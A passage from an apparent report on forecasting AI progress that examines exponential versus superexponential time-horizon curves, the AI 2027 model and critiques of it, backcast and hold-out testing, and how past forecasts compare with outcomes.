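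They acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They say that it is unfair to compare errors across models fitted in different ways, that all the errors were measured on the data used for fitting, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that multiplying base and reasoning needs much more validation. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and describe their work as an alternative, not a definitive rebuttal. A later version, presented as a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, has a much firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The aim stated in its abstract is still to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and the evidence supports that aim better than it supports the title.

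### A curve that reaches infinity

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* gave a 45% weight to growth in the opposite direction, with each doubling of the horizon taking 10% less time than the one before. The curve follows from that rule. Let H₀ be the starting horizon, T₀ the time the first doubling takes, and α the reduction, here 0.1. (This α has nothing to do with the exponent on research labour in the takeoff equations.) The time needed for n doublings is

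t = T₀ × (1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + ... + (1 − α)^(n−1)) = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

Rearranging gives (1 − α)^n = 1 − αt/T₀, and taking logarithms gives n. Since the horizon after n doublings is H₀ × 2^n, the result is

H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With α = 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. As t approaches T₀/α, the bracket approaches zero and H grows without limit. The *AI 2027* model started with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months, so with this α the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The table shows how many months the curve takes to reach three horizons from that start, for different values of α. A working month is again 167 hours.

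| Reduction per doubling | One working month | Ten working years | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 42 | 73 | never |
| 5% | 34 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 28 | 37 | 45 |
| 20% | 20 | 22 | 22.5 |

These figures leave out any speed-up from AI doing research, which the *AI 2027* model added separately. This speed-up is easy to confuse with the 10% rule because both bend the curve upwards. AI assistance makes effective compute grow faster, while the 10% rule reduces the effective compute needed for each new doubling. The AI Futures Project expects this reduction for time horizons but not for every measure of capability. Its best guess is that the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute.

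The formula T₀/α does not include the starting horizon H₀. A physicist who writes under the name titotal objected that the model therefore predicts an infinite horizon on the same date whether AI can now do tasks of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland replied that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the first doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a less capable AI must be at an earlier, slower part of the same curve. With a horizon of one minute instead of 15, the first doubling should take about 6.8 months instead of 4.5, and the horizon would become infinite after 68 months instead of 45.

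This answers the objection about nanoseconds, but the date at which the horizon becomes infinite depends heavily on two uncertain numbers: the length of the first doubling and the percentage by which each later doubling is shorter than the last. If the first doubling takes seven months, as in METR's original trend, and the reduction is 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months. If the reduction is 5%, it takes 140 months. The *AI 2027* model fixed the reduction at 10% in every simulation that used this curve. Moss fitted a different curve that also becomes infinite at a finite date to METR's data, and was no more certain of that date afterwards. The quadratic that fitted well never becomes infinite, so evidence that growth is superexponential would not be evidence for a curve that does.

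The graph that many readers saw on the *AI 2027* website did not come from the timelines model. It showed a simplified trajectory in which each doubling of the horizon was supposed to take 15% less time than the last. The AI Futures Project later found that a bug had applied the 15% to doublings of the logarithm of the horizon instead. The published curve rose faster during 2025 than a typical simulation from the model, but reached a similar level by the start of 2027.

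### Must the horizon become infinite?

The shrinking-doubling formula needs a reason behind it, since the data do not single it out. The main one offered by the AI Futures Project, which METR also gave when it introduced time horizons, has three premises:

1. At some point an AI will be better than the best people at coding tasks of every length.
2. The length of a task is the time people need to complete it, so an AI that beats people at every length has an infinite horizon.
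3. Companies will reach this point with a finite amount of effective compute.

An exponential curve never becomes infinite at a finite point, so if all three premises are true, the horizon must at some stage grow faster than exponentially.

The second premise is the most disputed. Lifland thinks people often disagree about it because they define a horizon differently. Some treat a task's length as a measure of its intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps it takes. An infinite horizon then sounds absurd, because a task with more steps will always exist, however capable the AI is. On the definition Lifland uses, an AI has an infinite horizon if it can complete every task that people can. He sees the appeal of intrinsic difficulty but knows of no precise version that a forecaster could extrapolate. METR's data also measure tasks by how long they take people, so a forecaster who switched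 to intrinsic difficulty might lose the trend.

Even with human times, beating people is not quite the same as succeeding 80% of the time. If an AI has a constant chance per hour of making a mistake it cannot recover from, its success rate falls towards zero as tasks get longer. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per hour, the 80% horizon is about 2,200 hours, or a little over a working year. Cutting the risk tenfold makes the horizon ten times as long, but the horizon stays finite unless the risk is zero. If AI companies halved the risk at regular intervals, the horizon would grow exponentially for as long as they continued.

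Lifland accepts that the success rate could fall below 80% on extremely long tasks, but he thinks it will more likely level off above 80% or even rise as tasks get longer. His definition of success gives an AI as much time as a typical programmer at the company would need, and a proportionate share of the computing power, so longer tasks come with more time to recover from mistakes. METR's paper doesn't set these limits on time and computing power.

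He illustrates this with human programmers who work 100 times as fast as normal, so they could make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. This holds only if the attempts fail for unrelated reasons and the programmers can tell which one worked. Both conditions are harder to meet on a project that takes years, because a wrong early decision may affect every attempt and go unnoticed for a long time.

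Another complication is that METR times only successful attempts. If only one expert in fifty could complete a project, and that expert needed ten years, METR's method would make it a ten-year task. An AI that completed half of such projects would be far more capable than most experts, yet its 50% horizon could be ten years. The AI that matters for a forecast could therefore arrive while the horizon is still finite.

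In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kokotajlo defends the infinite horizon by arguing that a horizon of length X naturally means an employer should use the AI for coding tasks much shorter than X and hire a person for tasks much longer than X. On that reading, if the trend were exponential, people would always remain the better choice for sufficiently long tasks. A forecaster who rejects this but still wants to keep an exponential trend has to define the horizon differently and then reconsider what horizon an Automated Coder would need.

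That is a good reason not to extend an exponential forever. But one premise of the argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length will exist, so the argument can't be evidence about when one will arrive. Someone who already thinks a horizon of a few years would be enough for an Automated Coder has no reason, from this argument, to expect one sooner.

### Do long tasks share skills?

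Lifland's second argument does concern how fast the horizon grows before it becomes infinite. He divides the skills that tasks require into specialised knowledge and what he calls long-horizon agency, which includes making plans, breaking a task into parts, and noticing and correcting mistakes. He argues that going from a horizon of one minute to two depends mostly on knowledge, while going from 1,000 years to 2,000 depends mostly on agency, because a project that long repeats the same cycle of planning, trying and correcting at every level.

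An AI that gets better at correcting its own mistakes gets better at nearly every long project, whereas knowledge of one programming language may help little with another. Lifland infers that progress on long tasks will come more suddenly, so each doubling of task length will need less additional effective compute than the one before. The inference depends on long tasks requiring similar skills. If a year-long project also requires kinds of knowledge that no short task requires, later doublings could be as hard as earlier ones or harder.

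Lifland estimated how much easier each doubling of the horizon gets by judging, from his own coding experience, how hard it would be to lengthen the horizon fourfold at different points. He made these judgments without looking at what they would imply for the model. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the one before. Comparing the one-week step with the step from one year to four years implied about 30%. He does not consider this strong evidence. For the December 2025 model he chose a median of 8%, partly because 30% fits past horizons poorly and seemed too aggressive compared with other trends.

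His estimates also suggest that the percentage reduction is not constant. He expects substantial acceleration to begin between horizons of weeks and months, so he thinks the formula is too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. He tried other functions but found none that fitted his intuitions better and was about as simple. Nguyen and Fithian's finding of a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is another reason to doubt the formula, since no constant reduction would produce it.

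### When the acceleration would begin

A forecaster who accepts both arguments still needs to know when the acceleration starts. Suppose the horizon starts at 15 minutes and doubles every 4.5 months until it reaches one working month, after which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. It reaches ten working years after about 65 months, compared with 37 months if doubling times shrink from the start and 73 months if growth stays exponential. Starting the acceleration at a horizon of one working month instead of 15 minutes removes almost four-fifths of its effect on that date, although both accelerating curves eventually become infinite.

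Lifland finds it conceivable that growth stays close to exponential until just before the horizon becomes infinite, but his best guess is that the change will be more gradual. Kokotajlo adds that a forecaster who expects a sudden jump should still be unsure when it will happen. If the jump could come this year, next year or later, the probability of an infinite horizon rises smoothly over time, even though the change is abrupt on each possible path. This is a fair reason to put some weight on early acceleration, but the forecaster still has to judge how much.

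titotal thought the recent speed-up in METR's trend was probably a blip or a move to a faster exponential, and Lifland agreed that it is not strong evidence for superexponential growth. Lifland thinks the data on past horizons are too sparse and noisy to count heavily either way, so he relies on the two theoretical arguments instead. After developing them, he concluded that the original model should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

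In December 2025 Kokotajlo also thought the speed-up was probably not the start of superexponential growth. Progress had accelerated on other benchmarks too, including some to which neither theoretical argument applies. His preferred explanation in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* is that in 2024 companies began to use much more computing power for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from success and failure on tasks. They could not keep increasing reinforcement learning at that pace once it made up most of their training, so he expected growth to fall back towards its long-run rate. He still thought it plausible, though unlikely, that superexponential growth had begun.

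Further measurements may not settle whether growth is exponential or faster. Starting from a 15-minute horizon, the exponential curve reaches 10 hours after two years and the *AI 2027* curve reaches 38 hours. That difference would be large enough to detect, but METR's suite has no tasks that long. Kokotajlo worried that by 2027 METR would have practically given up measuring horizons, because longer tasks cost so much more to build and to time. Forecasters might then be unable to tell whether the horizon was growing exponentially or about to become infinite.

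### How much the date depends on the curve

Kwa of METR found that the AI Futures Model's arrival date for the Automated Coder ranges from 2028 to 2049 depending on the choice of curve. The range is narrower with Kokotajlo's settings from December 2025, where switching to a pure exponential delayed the date from 2029 to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, in line with the more recent trend, the exponential gave 2030. Kokotajlo was not sure he should have kept his other settings fixed, since someone who believes in an exponential might also need to change the horizon required for an Automated Coder.

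That required horizon largely determines how much the choice of curve matters. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026 and uses a first doubling time of four months. It compares an exponential with a curve on which each doubling takes 8% less time than the last. As before, it leaves out AI's help with research and any slowdown in the growth of computing power.

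| 80% horizon required | Exponential | Each doubling 8% shorter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 29 months | 22 months | 6 months |
| One working year | 43 months | 30 months | 13 months |
| 125 working years | 71 months | 39 months | 32 months |

Kwa has called time horizons of both three years and 125 years "complete overkill" for automating enough coding that other parts of research become the bottleneck. If a one-month horizon is enough, the choice between these two curves changes the date by about half a year, and a forecaster can reasonably leave it open. If an Automated Coder needs a 125-year horizon, the curve has to cover nearly 18 doublings. Most of them lie beyond anything METR has measured, so the forecast depends mostly on theoretical arguments.

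## Testing models on the past

Since many curves fit past horizons about equally well, forecasters also check whether a model gives the right answers about past events. The simplest check is a backcast, which runs a model's equations backwards from the present. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. If horizons double every four months, they halve every four months going back, which gives 1.25 minutes for March 2023. GPT-4, released that month, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. With METR's original seven-month doubling time, the backcast gives about 13 minutes. The first estimate is too low and the second too high, each by a factor of just over three. A doubling time of five months would have been almost exactly right.

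A hold-out test fits a model to part of the data and checks its predictions against the rest. For example, a forecaster could draw a trend line through the time horizons of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and use it to predict the best horizon that November. On this line, the horizon doubles every 5.9 months and reaches about 170 minutes by November, a little over half the real figure. That miss is within METR's usual error for a single horizon, so it doesn't prove the line wrong.

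In a rolling test, the forecaster fits the model to all the data available at one date, predicts the next observation, adds that observation to the data, and repeats. This gives many predictions instead of one, so the forecaster can check whether the model tends to predict too high or too low, and whether its 90% intervals contain the actual value about 90% of the time.

### What a pass or a failure means

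If a backcast fails, either the model is wrong or the pace of progress has changed. Someone who thinks METR's trend sped up permanently in 2024 should expect a four-month doubling time to fail on earlier data, and can still use it to forecast. A successful backcast is weak evidence, because the modeller normally chose the parameters after seeing the past data, and other models would have succeeded too. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) shows two curves that fit METR's time horizons almost equally well, although by 2030 one reaches an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

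Passing a hold-out test is better evidence, but only for forecasts that cover about the same length of time as the test. Suppose the true doubling time is five months and a forecaster uses six. After nine months the forecast is too low by 0.3 doublings, or about 19%, which is too small an error to detect in METR's data. After five years it is too low by two doublings, or a factor of four.

Forecasts should also be compared with simple baselines. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) describes a rolling test with two baselines, the average of all past results and the most recent result alone. Methods that account for when each result was obtained predicted the next period better than the average did. AI improves so quickly that the average of past results is easy to beat. A trend line should at least predict better than the assumption that next month's AI will be as good as this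 month's.

### Knowing the outcome

Someone who runs a hold-out test in 2026 fits a model to earlier results and checks it against later ones, but they already know that progress sped up in 2024 and that reasoning models arrived. This knowledge may have affected their choice of curve, starting year or benchmark. If so, the held-out results influenced the model even though it wasn't fitted to them.

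Trying many versions has a similar effect. If worthless models each have a one-in-ten chance of passing a test by luck, and a modeller tries 20 unrelated ones, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. This can happen without any dishonesty, because people naturally keep adjusting a model that looks wrong and stop when it looks right.

Modellers have similar freedom in deciding which data to leave out. A graph on the *AI 2027* website omitted the two earliest AIs METR measured, GPT-2 and GPT-3. titotal objected that the curve looked worse with them included, and asked why GPT-3's 2 seconds should be meaningless if GPT-3.5's 8 seconds were not. The AI Futures Project answered that METR had measured the earliest AIs on a set of very short tasks that seem different in kind from the rest. That argument is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if the group had published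 its rule for excluding data before anyone compared the curve with the data.

### Hold-out tests of simple fits

Most hold-out tests in AI forecasting concern benchmark scores. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen related scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, to training compute. He found that compute predicts the average score over many tasks but not the scores on individual tasks. This is partly an effect of averaging, since surprises on different tasks tend to cancel out. A forecast about one dangerous or valuable skill can therefore be unreliable even when the trend in general ability is reliable.

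In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting scores. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. To predict the scores in each group after the first, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups. They evaluated the predictions only for models that were the best so far.

Two methods use an S-curve to predict the benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. The other four first use a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then an S-curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score. One general measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The other is a combination of benchmark scores, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The table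 gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The method that did best uses only release dates and the general trend in ability. This is convenient because AI companies publish release dates but mostly keep their training compute secret. The ranking is shaky, though, because few models set a new record, some test periods lasted only two months, and the best of six methods will usually look somewhat better than it is.

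Pimpale and colleagues then used the Elo method to forecast scores on three benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools such as a command line to work through tasks in many steps. For January 2026, they predicted that an agent with a simple set-up would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and that one with the best available set-up would score 87%. The corresponding predictions for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, were 55% and 66%. They also predicted a score of 0.73 on RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of a human expert in AI research engineering. These forecasts looked 11 months ahead, and the rolling test had not included agent benchmarks.

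On SWE-bench Verified, the higher forecast did fairly well. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models available that January. That score was about six points below the prediction, less than the method's typical error of 9.5 points in the rolling test. One comparison isn't enough to show that the method works this far ahead, particularly because scores near the top of a benchmark have little room to vary.

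In a newer and much larger test, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed about 7,000 versions of AI models. For each amount of training computing power, they estimated the score that 98% of models do not exceed, which is roughly the best a developer could hope for. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, over four periods ending in March 2025. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models at or below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics the boundary kept rising, so models of the same size scored better than the earlier data implied.

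This test shows that the relationship between compute and the best scores held from one period to the next, though most periods were only three months long. It doesn't test extrapolation to larger models, because Zhang and colleagues scored only models within the range of compute in the earlier data. Accounting for compute also reduced the error less than one might expect. Across all six benchmarks, the average error in the share of models under the boundary was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute.

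### When the methods or the measurements change

Forecasts often fail because companies change how they train AI, as the rise in mathematics suggests. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested a different kind of prediction, in which AI judges assess a model's work and a formula turns their judgments into an estimate of its capability. When the paper repeated the test on earlier periods, the method failed in early 2025, when reasoning models appeared. Judges from before that time underestimated the new models. Pimpale and colleagues had worried about the same change, since nearly all their data came from models that improved mainly through more initial training. A rolling test can show how badly a method handled the last such change, but one change is not enough to estimate how often they happen.

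Changing how AIs are measured can also make progress appear to speed up or slow down. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the horizons of seven AIs on METR's older and newer task suites. Each doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, though with only seven AIs the ratio could be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.39. At a ratio of 1.2, a seven-month doubling time on the old suite would become 5.8 months on the new one without any change in the AIs. Someone who fitted a trend to the old horizons and tested it on the new ones would therefore see an acceleration caused by the change of tasks.

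### The AI 2027 backcast

Takeoff models have had fewer tests of this kind, and the best-known one began with a critic. The *AI 2027* timelines model multiplies the pace of algorithmic research by a factor that grows as AI improves. With Eli Lifland's median settings, the multiplier starts at about 1.1 in early 2025, meaning that AI tools make research 10% faster than it would be without them, and reaches 8.5 when AI becomes a superhuman coder. In between, the published code used this formula:

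multiplier = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^(p/P)

Here p is the progress made since the start, in months at the 2024 pace, and P is the total progress needed, about 60 months in Lifland's settings. When p is half of P, the multiplier is the square root of 1.1 × 8.5, or about 3.06.

titotal ran the model backwards by making p negative. With the settings of Nikola Jurkovic, the other main forecaster, the multiplier for 2022 came out at about 0.6. Since 1 means research without any AI, the model implied that AI had made research in 2022 about 40% slower. It also implied that research sped up by over 80% between 2022 and 2025. Jurkovic's own estimate was that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster in 2022–2024 than it would otherwise have been. titotal calculated that, for the formula to give 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the multiplier for a superhuman coder would have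 to be only 1.17, which would remove nearly all of the feedback from the model.

The AI Futures Project replied that the formula was a bug. Lifland had meant to apply the same method to the multiplier minus 1, which is the speed-up itself:

multiplier = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^(p/P)

He thought doubling a speed-up was about equally hard at any level, so going from 10% to 20% would take about as much progress as going from 100% to 200%. This version cannot fall below 1. The table compares the two formulas, with P at 60 months.

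| Progress relative to early 2025 | −30 months | −15 months | 0 | +30 months | +60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.10 | 3.06 | 8.50 |
| Intended formula | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.87 | 8.50 |

The formulas agree at the start and at the end, the two points Lifland had thought about. They differ most in what they imply about the past, but the same mistake also made the forecast too fast between those two points. Correcting it delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months.

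The correction also changed which horizon curve matched METR's record. Before it, the exponential curve gave a decent backcast and the superexponential curve a poor one. Afterwards, the superexponential curve matched well and the exponential curve did worse on the three earliest AIs. The exponential curve assumed a doubling time of about 4.5 months, much shorter than the historical seven, so horizons should have shrunk too quickly going back in time. The bug partly cancelled this error by making past research artificially slow, so the original backcast would have misled anyone who used it to choose between the curves.

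The AI Futures Project says the good match after the correction was largely luck, because nobody had checked the model's backcasts before publication. Checking them would have revealed the bug. Backcasts of takeoff models may be most useful for catching errors like this. A multiplier below 1 makes no sense under the model's own definition, so a modeller can notice the problem without good historical data.

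Before looking at the new backcast, the group collected six people's estimates of how much past AIs had sped up research, to check the corrected multiplier against them. The backcast agreed with the estimates within their uncertainty. Collecting the estimates first kept anyone from adjusting them to fit the curve, but they were still guesses, two of them by Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves. The group acknowledges that it had no measured values to compare with.

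The AI Futures Project made other corrections in response to titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few small fixes of its own. With Lifland's settings, these changes moved the median date in the time horizon version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group regards revisions of this size as normal in a young field. Even if they are normal, an error of more than two years in a forecast that looked just over two years ahead is a good reason to run such checks before publishing.

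### Why the past contains so little feedback

Even a perfect backcast would have been a weak test of the model's most important part, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI progress. If the corrected formula is right, AI made algorithmic research only about 3% faster in late 2023. Suppose AI made all AI progress 3% faster for a whole year. With a seven-month doubling time, horizons would double 1.77 times in that year instead of 1.71, so the best horizon would end the year about 4% longer. That difference is far too small for METR to detect. A takeoff model would therefore match the data up to 2024 equally well with or without its feedback loop.

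Kwa did not test his simplified model on earlier data. In his note for METR, he writes that a backtest is probably not feasible because "automation was minimal before 2025", and automation is the main thing he models. A trend extrapolation does not model automation, so the years before 2025 are a fair test of it. A takeoff model that matches those years has passed the same test as the trend line, so the match gives no reason to prefer its forecast over the trend line's for the years when feedback is strong.

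In principle, the past can test other parts of a takeoff model, such as how software progress responds to more researchers and more chips, but even for these there is little public data. In Costa's sample of 62 AI systems, only seven have both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. Companies that keep their AI models private often don't disclose training compute, and all the METR horizons in the sample are for such models. Of the 71 quantitative results that Costa collected, 52 come from METR's newer task suite. If several forecasting models match those results, the matches aren't independent confirmations, because any flaw in the tasks affects all of them.

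### The uplift backtest

By the start of 2026, AI was doing enough of the work for Kwa to attempt a rough test. He started with a figure from the AI Futures Model's website, which put the coding labour AI gave leading companies as equivalent to having 1.6 times as many programmers. Under his formula for labour uplift, AI was doing 37.5% of the work. He assumed the share had been at most 20% a year earlier.

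If automation follows an S-curve, its log-odds rise in a straight line as AI improves. The log-odds of a share f are ln(f/(1 − f)). Automation rose from 20% to 37.5% during 2025, which raised its log-odds from −1.39 to −0.51, an increase of about 0.88. Reaching 95% automation, where the log-odds are 2.94, requires a further increase of 3.46. At the pace of 2025, that would take just under four years, until about the end of 2029.

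Kwa drew a more cautious conclusion. He estimated that the best time horizon grows about eightfold for each rise of 0.88 in the log-odds. This puts 95% automation at a horizon of around 14 years, whereas the AI Futures Model required 125 years for an Automated Coder. He argued that automation should therefore be nearly complete before about 2045, even if horizon doublings never get easier, and that the model's 2049 date for that case was already doubtful. The date would be earlier if automation had started rising even more steeply.

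Lifland replied that forecasters have very little evidence about present uplift or about the path it follows. He also questioned whether an S-curve, and the conversion from a share of tasks to uplift, are good assumptions. The calculation depends heavily on both inputs:

| Automated share, January 2025 | Automated share, January 2026 | Rise in log-odds | Further years to 95% at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
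| 10% | 37.5% | 1.69 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 37.5% | 0.88 | 3.9 |
| 30% | 37.5% | 0.34 | 10.3 |
| 20% | 25% | 0.29 | 14.1 |
| 20% | 44% | 1.16 | 2.7 |

All these values are plausible, and those for January 2026 are within Kwa's own range. The last row uses an uplift of 1.8 because Lifland explained during the exchange that the 1.6 on the website was out of date. That correction alone moves the predicted date of 95% automation more than a year earlier, although both numbers were the AI Futures Project's median guesses, not measurements.

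Kwa's method is still a good one because two reliable measurements of uplift, taken a year or more apart, could confirm or refute the claim that automation is rising steeply. Lifland accepted that uplift might narrow the forecast slightly more than time horizons do, but doubted that it would narrow it much without better data. Kwa agreed that the data need to improve.

### Twelve thousand years of economic growth

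The world economy provides a much longer record of growth that feeds on itself, through the loop between population and new ideas. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a model of this process to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In the model, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

Y is world output, and s and δ are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential on average. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the first term by 46%. Like the superexponential horizon curves, output in the model reaches infinity at a finite date, with a median of 2047.

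Roodman's model fits the whole record very well. When he simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the starting point, real output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. But this test is circular, because the model's parameters already reflected the Industrial Revolution. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), points this out and uses a rolling test to avoid the problem.

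For each date from 1600 onwards, he fitted the model only to earlier data and simulated forward to the next observation. The fit to data up to 1700 gave a range of outcomes for 1820, and actual output was at the 95th percentile of that range. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to the faster growth of the preceding decades. If the model were right, the chance of three given observations in a row all being above the 90th percentile would be one in a thousand. The four observations since 1990 were all at low percentiles, because growth had been slower and steadier than the model predicted.

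The rolling test found two failures that didn't show in the overall fit. Growth sped up more abruptly in the nineteenth century than the earlier record implied, so an extrapolation made in 1700 would have been too low. Growth then stopped speeding up, and anyone who extrapolated the acceleration in 1990 would have expected too much. Roodman concludes that the model captures the long-run tendency to accelerate but can't accommodate events as large and sudden as the Industrial Revolution.

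*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of his, offers an explanation for why the model wrongly predicted that growth would accelerate after 1990. If ideas get harder to find, as takeoff models assume, steady growth requires a steadily growing population of researchers. Growth accelerates only if higher output also produces more people. For most of history it did, but over the past century or so rising incomes have gone together with smaller families in most of the world. The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. An economic model in which higher output stopped producing more people would not have predicted the acceleration.

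Takeoff models assume that AI systems doing research will restore the feedback loop. The historical record supports the idea that growth can accelerate while such a loop operates, but data from before 2025 provide no evidence on whether AI can take the place of additional people.

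## Forecasts compared with what happened

Published forecasts are a stricter test than backcasts because nobody could adjust them to fit the outcome. By October 2026, several forecasts about AI progress since early 2025 could be checked.

Some of the forecasts come from *AI 2027*. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) describe the horizon curves behind that scenario in *Timelines Forecast*. Others come from a survey that 421 people answered around the start of 2025. Epoch AI reports the results in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Another is a forecast Ajeya Cotra made in early 2026, which she describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

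| Date made | Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Cotra: yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 30% | about 200% |
| Around January 2025 | Survey: RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Around January 2025 | Survey: FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Around January 2025 | Survey: OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Around January 2025 | Survey: Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
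| Around January 2025 | Survey: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Around January 2025 | Survey: annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| February 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues: RE-Bench, January 2026 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| March 2025 | METR's 2019–2025 trend: 50% horizon, February 2026 | 3.2 hours | about 12 hours |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
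| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| April 2025 | Lifland and Jurkovic, exponential curve: 80% horizon, April 2026 | 1.9 hours | 3.1 hours |
| April 2025 | Lifland and Jurkovic, accelerating curve: 80% horizon, April 2026 | 2.4 hours | 3.1 hours |
| February 2026 | Ge and colleagues' S-curve: ceiling on the 50% horizon | under 4 hours | at least 16 hours |
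| Early 2026 | Cotra: 50% horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | at least 16 hours by spring |

Of the 14 predictions whose dates have passed, 12 were too low, two of them only barely. The other two, both about SWE-bench Verified, were too high. The 12 are not independent evidence, because the horizon forecasts all depend on METR's tasks and on a handful of AIs.

### METR's seven-month trend

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. METR's trend from 2019 to 2025, one doubling every 207 days, implied a best horizon of 3.2 hours by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out. METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, nearly two doublings above the trend.

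Part of the difference may come from the change of tasks in January 2026. When METR moved to its larger suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131 without any change in the AIs. If the new suite raised Opus 4.6's estimated horizon by 55%, as it did for GPT-5, the old suite would have given 7.7 hours, still more than twice the prediction. METR's March 2026 correction does not explain the gap, because the 12-hour figure already includes it.

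METR had seen that its long-run trend might be too slow. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR noted in its original report that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, though this was based on only six AIs. Those rates would have given a horizon of between 5 and 14 hours for February 2026. The recent trend turned out to be more accurate, but nobody could have been confident of that in advance with only six data points.

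A year later, Cotra also had to choose between the long-run trend and a faster one. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster trend continued, and put her 80th percentile at 40 hours. METR soon estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, more than half of the way from five hours to 24, counted in doublings. Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but she concluded that she had been too cautious.

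Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar experience. Its author found that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 performed well above his expectations, but he gave this little weight because he reasoned that some models will always be larger jumps than others. Opus 4.6 then exceeded the expectations he formed after that.

### The S-curve's ceiling

Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve, whose ceiling is just under four hours, to data that ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Opus 4.5, released a few days later, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same task suite. That estimate was above the ceiling, but its confidence interval extended down to 1 hour 49 minutes, so this result alone could not refute the curve. Opus 4.6 came out in the same week as the paper. Even after METR's largest suggested corrections, which overlap, its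 horizon would probably be well above four hours. METR later estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

Their two-part model of base and reasoning ability also forecast too little progress. It levels off in July 2026, when METR's seven-month trend would have reached about five hours. Opus 4.6 had already passed that level in February 2026.

These results rule out a plateau at a few hours, but not one at a few days or weeks. They also don't refute the more general claim that continued exponential growth needs new advances as large as reasoning. Growth still showed little sign of slowing in August 2026, when the AI Futures Project estimated that the Epoch Capabilities Index was rising by 15 points a year.

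### The AI 2027 horizon curves

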